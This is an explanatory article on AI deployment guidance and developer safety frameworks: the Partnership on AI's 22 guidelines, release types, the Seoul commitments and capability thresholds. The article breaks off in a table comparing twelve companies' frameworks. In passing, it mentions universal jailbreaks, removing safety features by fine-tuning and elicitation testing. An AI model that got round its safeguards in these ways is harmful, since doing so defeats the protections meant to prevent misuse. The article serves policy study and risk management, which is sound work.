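# Deployment protocols for large AI models and developers' risk-management frameworks

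## What these documents are and where they came from

A deployment protocol for large AI models is a published list of practices for organisations that train such models and let other people use them. It covers testing before release, limits on access at release, and monitoring afterwards. The main example is *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. AI companies also write their own risk-management frameworks, which set out which model abilities would be dangerous and how the company would respond. Standards bodies and university researchers publish general methods for managing AI risks. Most of this material dates from 2022 or later, and much of it first appeared within a few months in autumn 2023.

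### Basic terms

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and treats "general-purpose AI model", the phrase in European Union law, as a near-synonym. The Partnership on AI instead defines a foundation model by its purpose, as one with generally applicable functions for use in many contexts. The difference rarely matters, since both definitions include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so which models qualify changes over time. In August 2024, Barrett and colleagues counted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B among them, but newer models have since surpassed both.

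A model provider is an organisation that trains a foundation model on which others may build. The Partnership on AI distinguishes it from the firms that supply chips, cloud computing and data, and from application developers, who build products on top of the model. Consumers use those products, and affected users may feel the effects without using the products themselves. With a medical application, for example, the doctor is the consumer and the patient is the affected user. One firm can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by training its GPT models and running ChatGPT.

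Deployment means making a model available for use, and the way a provider does it determines how much control the provider keeps. Many providers offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive answers. The customer never holds the model, so the provider can limit what customers do with it, watch for abuse and close accounts. In an open-weights release, the provider publishes the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), and anyone can download and run them. Barrett and colleagues point out that the provider then has effectively no way to shut down what other people build with those weights. A leak or theft of the weights has the same result. Openness has benefits, including outside review and wider use, but Barrett and colleagues argue that developers can get many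 of these by other means, or by openly releasing only smaller, less capable models.

In a staged release, the provider widens access in steps, with checks between them. It might start with its own staff, then add outside testers, then paying customers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers who plan to publish a model's weights go through such stages first, which makes sense because publication is the only step that can't be reversed.

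Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as misuse filters, access limits and protection of the weights against theft. A system card is a public document that a provider issues with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer may leave out details such as security vulnerabilities, which could help an attacker, especially if auditors can still see them.

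### Three kinds of document

Deployment guidance is an industry protocol that several organisations write together for model providers in general. The Partnership on AI (2023) consulted people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for its guidance, as well as from research institutes such as the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It offers the guidance as "guidelines for voluntary action", so a provider that ignores them breaks no law, and breaks a promise only if it has separately agreed to follow them.

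A developer framework is one company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its own models. The company writes it mainly for its own staff, but publishes it so that outsiders can hold the company to it. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. At first the only formal check was internal. Anthropic (2023), for example, required its board to approve any change to its policy, after consulting a body called the Long Term Benefit Trust. California's Senate Bill 53, which the evaluation non-profit METR excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), now obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a developer that ignores its framework can be breaking the law as well as its own commitment. *Evaluating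 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, gives their growing use in legislation as a reason for studying them closely.

Risk-management standards are broader. They set out a method for finding, measuring and treating risks that many kinds of organisations can use, whether or not they train foundation models. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 23894, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Because the method is general, other groups write profiles, which adapt a standard to one technology or one type of user. Barrett and colleagues wrote one at the University of California, Berkeley, for developers of foundation models.

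These standards are also voluntary, with no direct penalty for ignoring them. Barrett and colleagues describe their profile as part of "soft law", meaning norms that developers have reasons to follow and that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. Contracts can also give developers a reason to follow a standard. Barrett and colleagues note that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has recommended that government procurement rules require suitable AI standards and practices such as audits.

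The names of these documents don't reliably show which kind they are. METR calls the companies' own frameworks "corporate protocols", and Anthropic, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, describes its policy as a series of "technical and organizational protocols" that it is adopting unilaterally. The Partnership on AI gave its guidance the working title "Shared Protocols" but published it as a framework. NIST's standard is also called a framework. From here on, "deployment guidance" means the joint industry kind, chiefly the Partnership on AI's, "developer framework" means a company's policy for its own models, and "risk-management standard" means the general kind, which profiles adapt.

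### From 2022 to the Seoul commitments

The earliest of these joint efforts was *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued on 2 June 2022 and which appeared on OpenAI's site. All three companies sold access to language models. The document advised providers to prohibit misuse such as spam and fraud, and to build systems that enforce the prohibition. It also advised them to evaluate their models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, disclose what they learn about misuse, and hold high standards for the working conditions of the people who review model outputs.

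The three companies based these recommendations on their experience with APIs. They hoped the recommendations would also be useful for open-source releases, but several depend on controlling access to the model. A provider can cap the number of requests a customer sends to its servers, or approve an application before it goes live, but it can't do either with a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

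Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Percy Liang, the director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, supplied statements of support. But Liang noted that the principles came from the perspective of model developers, and called for more voices from academia and civil society because the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as its result.

The Partnership on AI had the wider membership that Liang was asking for. According to its own timeline in *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), it formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI in December 2022, with members from the American Civil Liberties Union as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta. In April 2023, *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety* announced that dozens of experts would meet that month to start on the protocols. The Partnership chose to begin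 with deployment because the way a provider releases a model affects how far it spreads and what happens to the people it reaches. It released the finished guidance, which contained 22 guidelines, for public comment on 24 October 2023.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first developer framework, took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. As examples of the scale, Anthropic gave a death toll in the thousands or damage costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic credited the underlying idea to ARC Evals, now called METR, and hoped that other laboratories would adopt similar policies and compete on safety. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

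In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading companies to set out their safety policies ahead of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Six did so on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The same day, the UK government put forward a set of emerging practices in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. One of these, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembled Anthropic's approach. Under it, a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor and at what level of dangerous ability it would slow down or pause.

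The Berkeley group published version 1.0 of its profile in November 2023 (UC Berkeley, *NIST 2023 RFI on AI EO*, 2024). By then, more than 70 people had given the group input or feedback, according to *Future Proof?*, a set of slides by the profile's lead author, Barrett (2023).

Only a few companies had chosen to adopt developer frameworks before 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of a second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies had signed, each promising to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them. Nine were from the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were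 Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

The full text, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), specifies what a framework must contain. A company has to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also say how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies also make commitments about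 internal responsibility and resources, public reporting, and explaining how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing the risks.

Under these commitments, the companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted actors "as appropriate", so two companies could both keep the commitments while accepting quite different levels of risk. They may base a threshold on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the deployment setting, provided that someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments are voluntary and set no penalty for breaking them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them in the British government's announcement but added that regulation would "obviously"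 have to accompany them.

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of signatories to twenty. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, all from signatories. Counts vary slightly depending on what qualifies as a framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, puts the number at "more than a dozen" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

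### Why several efforts began at once

In October 2023, developers had little law to follow. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft. According to Barrett's summary, it dealt largely with specific end uses of AI, and provisions for foundation models were still under discussion. On a slide, Barrett wrote only "on the way (?)" about US legislation. The Partnership on AI thought voluntary norms were worth developing partly because nobody yet knew the technology's full effects, and it intended its protocols to complement regulation, not replace it.

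There was also little shared practice to draw on. The UK government acknowledged in October 2023 that safety best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist, and Barrett called best practice "relatively nascent". When the Partnership on AI started work, it cited the lack of agreement on which risks mattered most and how to reduce them as a reason to involve many kinds of organisation.

The founders of these efforts also had different concerns. The Partnership on AI wanted to bridge the outlooks of AI scientists and AI ethicists, so its guidance covers bias, the treatment of data workers and overreliance on AI systems as well as malicious use. Anthropic was concerned about catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason for developer frameworks, saying that many companies already had risk-management policies for ordinary harms, but that those methods might be inadequate for harms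 that are extreme, possibly irreversible and still hypothetical. Researchers at Berkeley wanted to make general standards usable for foundation models, which meant covering both everyday and catastrophic harms. One document might have served all these purposes, but no organisation had the authority to write it.

The Bletchley summit partly explains why these documents appeared so close together. The British request clearly prompted the six companies' disclosures of October 2023, but the Partnership on AI had started work the previous year, and Anthropic published its policy more than a month before the summit.

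The groups behind these documents also had ties to one another. The Partnership on AI consulted the Berkeley centre that produced the profile, among other institutions, and Anthropic had a representative on the Partnership's steering committee in the same year that it published its own policy. Barrett described the Berkeley profile as separate from the Partnership's protocols but meant to complement and inform them. When these documents recommend the same practice, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for it than if the groups had worked independently.

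## What the Partnership on AI guidance asks of a model provider

The Partnership on AI publishes its guidance as an online form. A model provider picks its model type and planned release method, checks whether the release counts as a major update, and gets a list of guidelines for that combination. There are 22 guidelines in all, though most combinations get fewer. Each guideline has a short description and a set of practices, some of which the Partnership suggests as a minimum and others as extras.

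More than 40 institutions helped draft the guidance. IBM co-hosted the opening workshop in April 2023, and a working group met through that summer. Madhulika Srikumar, the Partnership's lead on AI safety, ran the project. Eight of the working group's 15 members came from technology companies like those the guidance advises, five from research and policy institutes, and two from the Partnership itself. The Partnership says the text doesn't represent the views of individual contributors or their organisations.

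### Choosing a model type and a release type

The form offers three model types: specialized, advanced and frontier. Specialized models do one narrow task and have little potential to cause harm elsewhere. The Partnership on AI's only example is a music generator.

Advanced models include general-purpose models, such as chatbots, and narrow models whose misuse would be more serious. A model counts as advanced if it can produce text, audio or video that people struggle to tell from the real thing, or if someone could misuse it for impersonation, disinformation or a chemical, biological or cyber attack. It also counts if it works across many contexts or handles several kinds of media. Examples include GPT-4, Claude and Llama, as well as voice impersonation, code generation and scientific models.

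For frontier models, the provider answers four questions:

- Does the model allow much more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art?
- Does it use parameters or computing power far beyond current standards?
- Does it show an ability to teach itself that exceeds current AI?
- Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the world, through a released interface or application?

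One "yes" is enough, and a provider whose model fits more than one type should choose the more capable type. The guidance uses "frontier" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it means the best models of the moment. GPT-4 and Claude were among the most capable models available in October 2023, but the Partnership called them advanced and gave "extremely large multimodal models" as its only frontier example, so it seems to have meant "frontier" for the next generation.

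The guidance covers four release types. In an open release, the provider publishes at least the model's weights. With restricted access, people can use the model only through the provider's API, cloud platform or interface. Closed development limits the model to the provider's staff and a few outside testers. A research release demonstrates an idea, a technique or an adapted version of an existing model, which would need much more work before commercial use. A provider that plans to widen access in stages selects its current stage and returns to the form at the next one.

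An update counts as significant if it greatly expands what a model knows or can do, brings new risks, or opens up new uses. Adding video to a text model or connecting a model to live databases would qualify. After such an update, the Partnership asks the provider to go through the existing list again "as appropriate".

### The 22 guidelines

The Partnership on AI groups the guidelines by stage, with five for research and development, six for before deployment and four for after it. Another seven concern a model's effects on society and apply throughout its life. The table shows how the guidelines apply to three of the possible combinations. "Baseline" means the provider's list includes at least one suggested minimum practice under that guideline, "extras only" means every practice is optional, and a dash means the guideline is not on the list.

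| Stage | Guideline | Frontier, restricted | Advanced, open | Specialized, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 1. Scan for new risks | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| | 2. Practise responsible iteration | Baseline | – | – |
| | 3. Assess security weaknesses | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| | 4. Produce a pre-systems card | Baseline | – | – |
| | 5. Set up risk-management structures | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
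| Before deployment | 6. Evaluate the model internally | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| | 7. Arrange external evaluation | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| | 8. Red-team the model and share findings | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| | 9. Report impacts and "key ingredients" | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| | 10. Write documentation for developers | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| | 11. Set safeguards against unsafe use | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
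| After deployment | 12. Monitor deployed systems | Baseline | Baseline | Extras only |
| | 13. Report incidents | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| | 14. Set decommissioning policies | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| | 15. Develop transparency reporting | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| Societal impact | 16. Support third-party inspection | Baseline | Extras only | – |
| | 17. Source labour responsibly | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
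| | 18. Check effects on human rights | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| | 19. Open channels for feedback | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| | 20. Measure environmental impact | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| | 21. Disclose synthetic content | Baseline | Baseline | – |
| | 22. Disclose severe labour-market risks | Baseline | – | – |

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails or how people could misuse it. Synthetic content is AI-generated material, which a provider can label visibly or mark with a hidden signal.

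Under "responsible iteration", a provider forecasts what a planned frontier model will be able to do, then starts development at a smaller scale, testing for risks and updating the forecast as it goes. It tries the model in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment. The Partnership describes this as an emerging practice that few people have explored.

A pre-systems card is a plan that the provider writes before research on a frontier model begins, whereas a system card is released with the finished model. It outlines the approach to training data, the planned tests and safety evaluations, and the development team. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, in a checklist version from November 2024, describes the card as a way to disclose these plans. But the baseline practices are only to produce the card, keep it current, and submit it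 to regulators where they require it. Sharing it with independent experts is an additional practice, as is writing a "safety case", which argues that the model is safe enough to develop. Where no regulator requires the card, a provider could therefore meet the baseline without showing it to anyone outside the company.

The "key ingredient list" is a public summary of what went into a model. It "can include" the computing power, the number of parameters, the architecture, the approach to training data and other documentation, so the provider decides what goes in. The provider should also disclose how it tested the model, what it found and where the testing had gaps. In some respects the Partnership asks less of frontier providers than of others. Its suggested ingredients for frontier models leave out dataset documentation, and providers may withhold items if publishing them would be risky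 enough. But it also asks frontier providers to disclose potential environmental and labour impacts.

A decommissioning policy sets out when the provider will restrict a model to fewer uses, suspend it while fixing a problem, or retire it. After an open release, the provider can only stop hosting the model or change its licence.

Guideline 17 covers the people who label training data and check model outputs, work the industry calls data enrichment. At a minimum, a provider should pay them more than the local living wage, or hire contractors that do. It should also give them instructions tested for clarity, let them opt out of tasks, and offer a simple way to report problems. Additional practices include running a pilot before a project starts, surveying workers, and disclosing new kinds of labour, such as red teaming.

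Guideline 22 also concerns work, but it covers the jobs that a frontier model might displace. Under it, the provider should consult experts and affected communities, then set a threshold for how severe the expected effects must be before it discloses them. The provider should then assess the likely effects and share its findings and methods.

### Minimum practices and extras

The Partnership on AI defines baseline practices as "suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance", and recommended practices as ways to exceed that minimum where they apply. The two often differ in how much the public learns. On human rights, the baseline is for a provider to set up impact assessments and improve them over time, while publishing the risks it found is a recommended practice. On transparency reporting, the baseline is to join efforts to agree on a standard, and releasing reports about usage and violations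 is recommended. Explaining how it monitors a deployed model is also a recommended practice. The baseline does include reporting in some areas, such as the key ingredient list and environmental impact.

A practice that is an extra can also become a minimum as models become more capable. Choosing outside red-teamers who are independent enough to look for flaws objectively is an extra for providers of advanced models but a minimum for providers of frontier models with restricted access. Similarly, testing whether someone could remove a model's safety features by training it further is an extra for specialized open models but a minimum for advanced open models.

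Third-party inspection is an exception to this pattern. For models released with restricted access, giving outsiders enough information to audit the model is a minimum for specialized and frontier models, but only an extra for advanced ones. The Partnership gives no reason for asking more of a specialized model, such as a music generator, than of an advanced one, such as a chatbot, and the difference may be a drafting error.

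Under the Partnership's 2023 guidance, the provider of an advanced open model should, at a minimum, build in safety features that people can't easily remove or bypass after release. Providers probably couldn't do this. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which the Partnership published nine months later, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) warned that developers can get around such features by fine-tuning a model, meaning training it further on new data. They described research on features that resist removal as being at a fairly early stage. A provider that took the 2023 wording literally might have had to keep its weights private.

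### How the list shrinks

Counting the guidelines on the Partnership on AI's web page gives these totals:

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Closed development | Research release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | 10 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 5 | 10 |
| Frontier | No list | 22 | 8 | 13 |

All 22 guidelines apply to a company that sells access to a frontier model through an API, but only 10 apply to one that publishes the weights of a music generator. Three of the other 12, on responsible iteration, the pre-systems card and labour-market risks, apply only to frontier models. The remaining nine would also apply to the music generator if it were an advanced model. They cover external evaluation, red teaming, incident reports, decommissioning, transparency reporting, third-party inspection, human rights, environmental impact and synthetic content.

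Some of this matters less than the count suggests, because red teaming is also a technique under guideline 1, which the second company still has to follow. The change to monitoring matters more, because it stays on the list only as a suggestion to "consider lightweight ongoing monitoring", for instance by reading what users write on the site that hosts the model. The company could therefore meet every minimum without ever checking what people do with its model.

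That may be reasonable for a simple music generator, the Partnership's own example of a low-risk model. But any model that makes audio people can't tell from the real thing meets one of the criteria for an advanced model, and the Partnership tells providers to choose the higher type when in doubt. As music generators improve, they can therefore move into the higher category, where 19 guidelines apply instead of 10, including the one on disclosing synthetic content.

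The Partnership says its guidelines become more extensive for "more capable models and more available release types". The number of guidelines does rise with capability, except in closed development, where specialized and advanced models both get five. It rises less consistently with availability. Models with restricted access get more guidelines than closed or research models, but open models never get more than restricted ones, even though the provider has the least control over open models. One likely reason is that many of the practices only work if the provider controls access.

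The five guidelines that appear on every list cover scanning for new risks, security, risk-management structures, internal evaluation and labour sourcing. So the Partnership expects even a company that never releases its specialized model to pay its data workers a living wage.

### What the guidance leaves to the provider

Providers choose their own model type and release type, and nobody checks their choices. A provider that calls its model advanced instead of frontier avoids only three guidelines under restricted access. The choice of release type can matter more, since an advanced model gets 19 guidelines as an open release but 10 as a research release. A release could fit both of these types if, for example, a company published the weights of an experimental model to show off a new technique. The Partnership on AI describes research releases as restricted, which should rule out some of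 these cases, but it gives no rule for choosing between release types, although it has one for model types.

The practices also leave room for judgement. Evaluations should be "comprehensive" and security testing "rigorous", but the Partnership doesn't specify how many tests a provider should run or what result should stop a release. A provider should also establish guidelines on when not to release a model, but the Partnership doesn't suggest what they should contain. The living wage is one of the few minimums an outsider could check against a number. The guidance has no overall score or pass mark.

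The Partnership describes the guidance as a framework for further research and action, and says it did not intend "a comprehensive set of instructions for implementation". It also says it wanted to avoid treating a model's size or generality as the only sign of risk, which a simple numerical cut-off would tend to do. There was also little agreement to draw on. As late as July 2024, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet spelled out the risk thresholds that might count against releasing a model openly.

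An outsider can use the guidance to check whether a provider has a particular practice, such as a channel for reporting incidents or a published ingredient list. It is much less useful for judging whether the practice is good enough, so two providers could both claim to follow the guidance while taking very different amounts of care.

### The map of risks

Alongside the guidelines, the Partnership on AI published a map that sorts risks along two axes. The first runs from model risks to application risks. Model risks come from the model itself, for example from bias in its training data or vulnerability to attacks. Application risks arise when people build products with the model or use it maliciously. The second axis runs from known risks, which rest on research or past experience, to speculative ones, which nobody has observed repeatedly or studied thoroughly.

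The map's 16 examples include hallucination (when a model makes things up), hate speech, fraud, non-consensual imagery, environmental impact, the treatment of data workers, and help with making biological weapons. The Partnership also labels each one as a malicious use, a risk to society or something else.

Providers don't enter any of this into the form, so the map doesn't affect which guidelines they get, but it helps explain what the guidelines are for. Under Guideline 1, providers should look for early signs of speculative risks. Documentation for developers and labels on synthetic media address some application risks, even though those risks appear in other companies' products. The Partnership leaves the rest mainly to those companies.

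A speculative risk becomes a known one as evidence builds up, so a map like this goes out of date. The Partnership expected the map to change as technology advanced and stakeholders gave input. It did not say how much evidence would move a risk from speculative to known, or what a provider should then do differently.

### Frontier models and open weights

A provider that selects "frontier" and "open" gets two short paragraphs of advice instead of the list. The Partnership on AI recommends that such providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have confidence in how they manage the risks. It reasons that these models may have abilities that nobody has tested enough in real use, so both misuse and effects on society are uncertain. Open access may become possible later if adequate safeguards are demonstrated.

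*Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford, summarises this as a recommendation against open release for the most capable models. That is a fair description of the starting point, but it leaves out the word "initially". The Partnership advises delay but doesn't say how long it should last, who would decide that the safeguards were adequate, or on what evidence.

The delay would end by itself for many models. Three of the four frontier criteria compare a model with the current state of the art, so a model that meets only those criteria stops being a frontier model once others catch up. Its provider can then select "advanced" and "open", and receive 19 guidelines and no advice to wait. This is partly reasonable, because by then people have had time to learn what models of that strength can do. But any serious risk from the model would remain unless someone had found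 a way to reduce it in the meantime.

### The 2024 expansion to other companies

The first version of the guidance addressed only model providers. According to the Partnership on AI's November 2024 blog post *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, many public commenters pointed out that others share responsibility once a model is widely available. The Partnership and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on the subject in April 2024. In July, Srikumar and colleagues published the results as 15 strategies for open models. Ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

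The Partnership on AI guidance assigns each strategy to one or more of four groups: model providers; model adapters, which fine-tune a model or make it run on other hardware; hosting services such as Hugging Face, where people find and download models; and application developers. Some groups lead on a strategy and others support it.

The work of preventing non-consensual intimate images, for example, has to be divided because no single party controls the whole path from training data to published image. A model provider can keep harmful material out of the training data. Providers and adapters can add filters, a hosting service can take down models tailored to make such images, and an application developer can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse.

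Model providers still have the most responsibility, with a leading role in 12 of the 15 strategies. They alone lead on filtering training data, testing for misuse, writing a licence that prohibits harmful uses, releasing in stages, and marking a model with a digital "fingerprint" so that others can trace it. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that licences are hard to enforce and that a determined person may be able to remove a fingerprint.

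Adapters lead on only one strategy, adding safety measures for a specific use, such as extra filters or further safety training, and they share that lead with application developers. They support seven other strategies, including testing and monitoring, and could try to preserve the original provider's safeguards. Srikumar and colleagues expect this group to need closer attention from policymakers as it matures, because changes to a model can create new risks.

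Hosting services lead on five strategies. They moderate the models on their sites, run channels for incident reports, act against users who break the rules, decide when to stop hosting a model, and publish transparency reports. A host could also review a model's documentation before allowing an upload, but this would fit badly with developers' practice of releasing software in small steps, and might turn the host from a neutral platform into a publisher. A host can see how people use a model it runs on its own computers, but not how they use a copy they have downloaded. Penalties depend on user accounts, so hosts can apply them more easily to people who upload models than to people who download them.

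Application developers lead on six tasks. They label AI-generated content, add safety measures suited to their product, monitor how people use it, take incident reports, penalise misuse and report on it publicly. They are often better placed than the provider to do this because they can see their own users.

The strategies rely on these groups cooperating, but Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that responsibilities can be neglected in long chains of companies. They also distinguish misuse from reckless use, where someone causes harm through ignorance or poor judgement. Better documentation can help a careless developer but does little to stop someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards. For that problem, they look partly to measures outside AI, such as security in biology laboratories.

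### Three checklists

In November 2024 the Partnership turned parts of the guidance into checklists for three situations: frontier models with restricted access, advanced models with open weights, and frontier models in closed development. The first checklist keeps all 22 guidelines. The other two differ from the website's version in ways that could confuse a provider.

For advanced open models, the checklist in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* contains the 15 strategies from July instead of the 19 guidelines on the website, so providers get quite different advice depending on which version they read. Unlike the guidelines, the strategies are not divided into minimum practices and extras, and they include a role for other companies. Much of their text describes what companies "could" do. They omit the living wage for data workers, human rights assessments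 and environmental reporting.

For closed frontier models, the website mistakenly lists the practices for pre-systems cards under the heading about security weaknesses. The closed-development checklist in the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* includes the missing security practices but leaves out the pre-systems card. It also lists outside red teaming as a minimum practice, while the website lists it as an extra.

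The website defines closed development as access for staff and a few testers, but the checklist also covers internal deployments, in which a company builds a model into its products without releasing the model itself. The Partnership on AI expected this to become more common, and compared it to the way companies use recommender systems. Such a model could affect members of the public every day, yet the checklist's eight guidelines include nothing on monitoring, incident reporting or decommissioning. Those omissions make sense for a model still in the laboratory, but much less sense for one inside a working product.

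### Agents and the frontier criteria

When it launched the guidance, the Partnership on AI promised an updated version in 2024 and regular updates to the model and release categories. It later published the value-chain strategies and the checklists, but no full revision has appeared. The list of publications on its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page ends in November 2024, and the website still uses the 2023 categories. The Partnership has continued to build on the guidance, including in a 2026 report on what 13 providers disclose about their models' impacts (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

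The "frontier" category has aged most, because of its criterion about acting directly in the world. In 2023 this criterion separated a few experimental systems from chatbots that only produced text. The Partnership on AI kept it in its 2024 checklist under the name "agentic AI". Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software and other tools, have since become ordinary products. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*, reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba had each contributed a project to a shared collection of open tools for building and running agents. *Governing agentic AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, shows that organisations' methods for governing agents are now also a subject of international reporting.

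If a provider applies the website's question literally, almost any model it offers as an agent counts as a frontier model, however modest its abilities. This matters little for a model with restricted access, since it only adds three guidelines to the 19 for an advanced model. It matters much more for a model with open weights, because the provider gets advice to restrict access first instead of a list of guidelines. The checklist's wording is looser: a model "could be considered" frontier if it meets at least some of the criteria. A provider could then decide that an ordinary agent doesn't qualify, but the criterion would no longer determine whether a model is frontier.

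The answer depends on what the provider offers as well as what the model can do. A company that publishes weights without tools could answer "no", even if users connect the model to a web browser or a bank account the same day, while a company that offers an identical model with a built-in browser would have to answer "yes".

A more useful test would have to distinguish between agents, perhaps by what they can access, how long they work unsupervised, or whether people can undo their actions. The Partnership has done some work on this. It named agents as its next focus in November 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* mentions new resources for assessing and governing them. One, listed on its website next to the deployment guidance, is a framework for deciding when an agent needs systems that detect failures as they happen. But these are separate publications, and the form for providers still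 has the question from 2023.

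## How developers' own frameworks decide on a release

The Partnership on AI leaves each provider to write its own rule for when not to release a model. Companies set out these rules in their developer frameworks, most of which follow roughly the same steps.

### From threat model to public report

A company starts with a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. It covers who would act, what currently stops them, and how the model would help. These details determine which safeguards are worth having. For example, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in May 2025 that one of its security standards need not protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. The weapons threat it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through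 a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through theft by one of a few employees.

The company then turns the threat model into a capability threshold. The excerpts METR collected on biological weapons show how much the wording matters. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline stays the same whatever OpenAI's rivals release. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so an ability that other models already provide might not count. Under this wording, the second company to build a dangerous model could face a less strict test than the first.

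Developers then evaluate the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and used a public benchmark of laboratory questions. Such tests show only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so a company has to try hard to draw out the model's full abilities, a process developers call elicitation. It should also act before a model reaches the threshold, because models improve between tests.

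Anthropic's first policy set that safety margin at sixfold between the current model and the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support confident predictions of how large the margin should be. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. They had to repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, or after six months of accumulated improvements.

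In August 2026, OpenAI applied a different kind of margin to its Astra model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. It tightened its controls then, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. This approach doesn't require forecasting how fast models will improve, but it gives the company less time to prepare.

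If a model crosses a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards. Besides securing the weights, it may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that detect and block misuse), and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted users.

Anthropic and OpenAI then decide internally whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and can review later decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

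Finally, the company publishes some of its evidence, usually in a system card. Outsiders then learn how the company reasoned, though often only on the day of release.

### What twelve companies share

METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, looking for nine elements. The table shows how many companies included each.

| Element | Companies | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
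| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards at deployment | 12 | – |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Elicitation of full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
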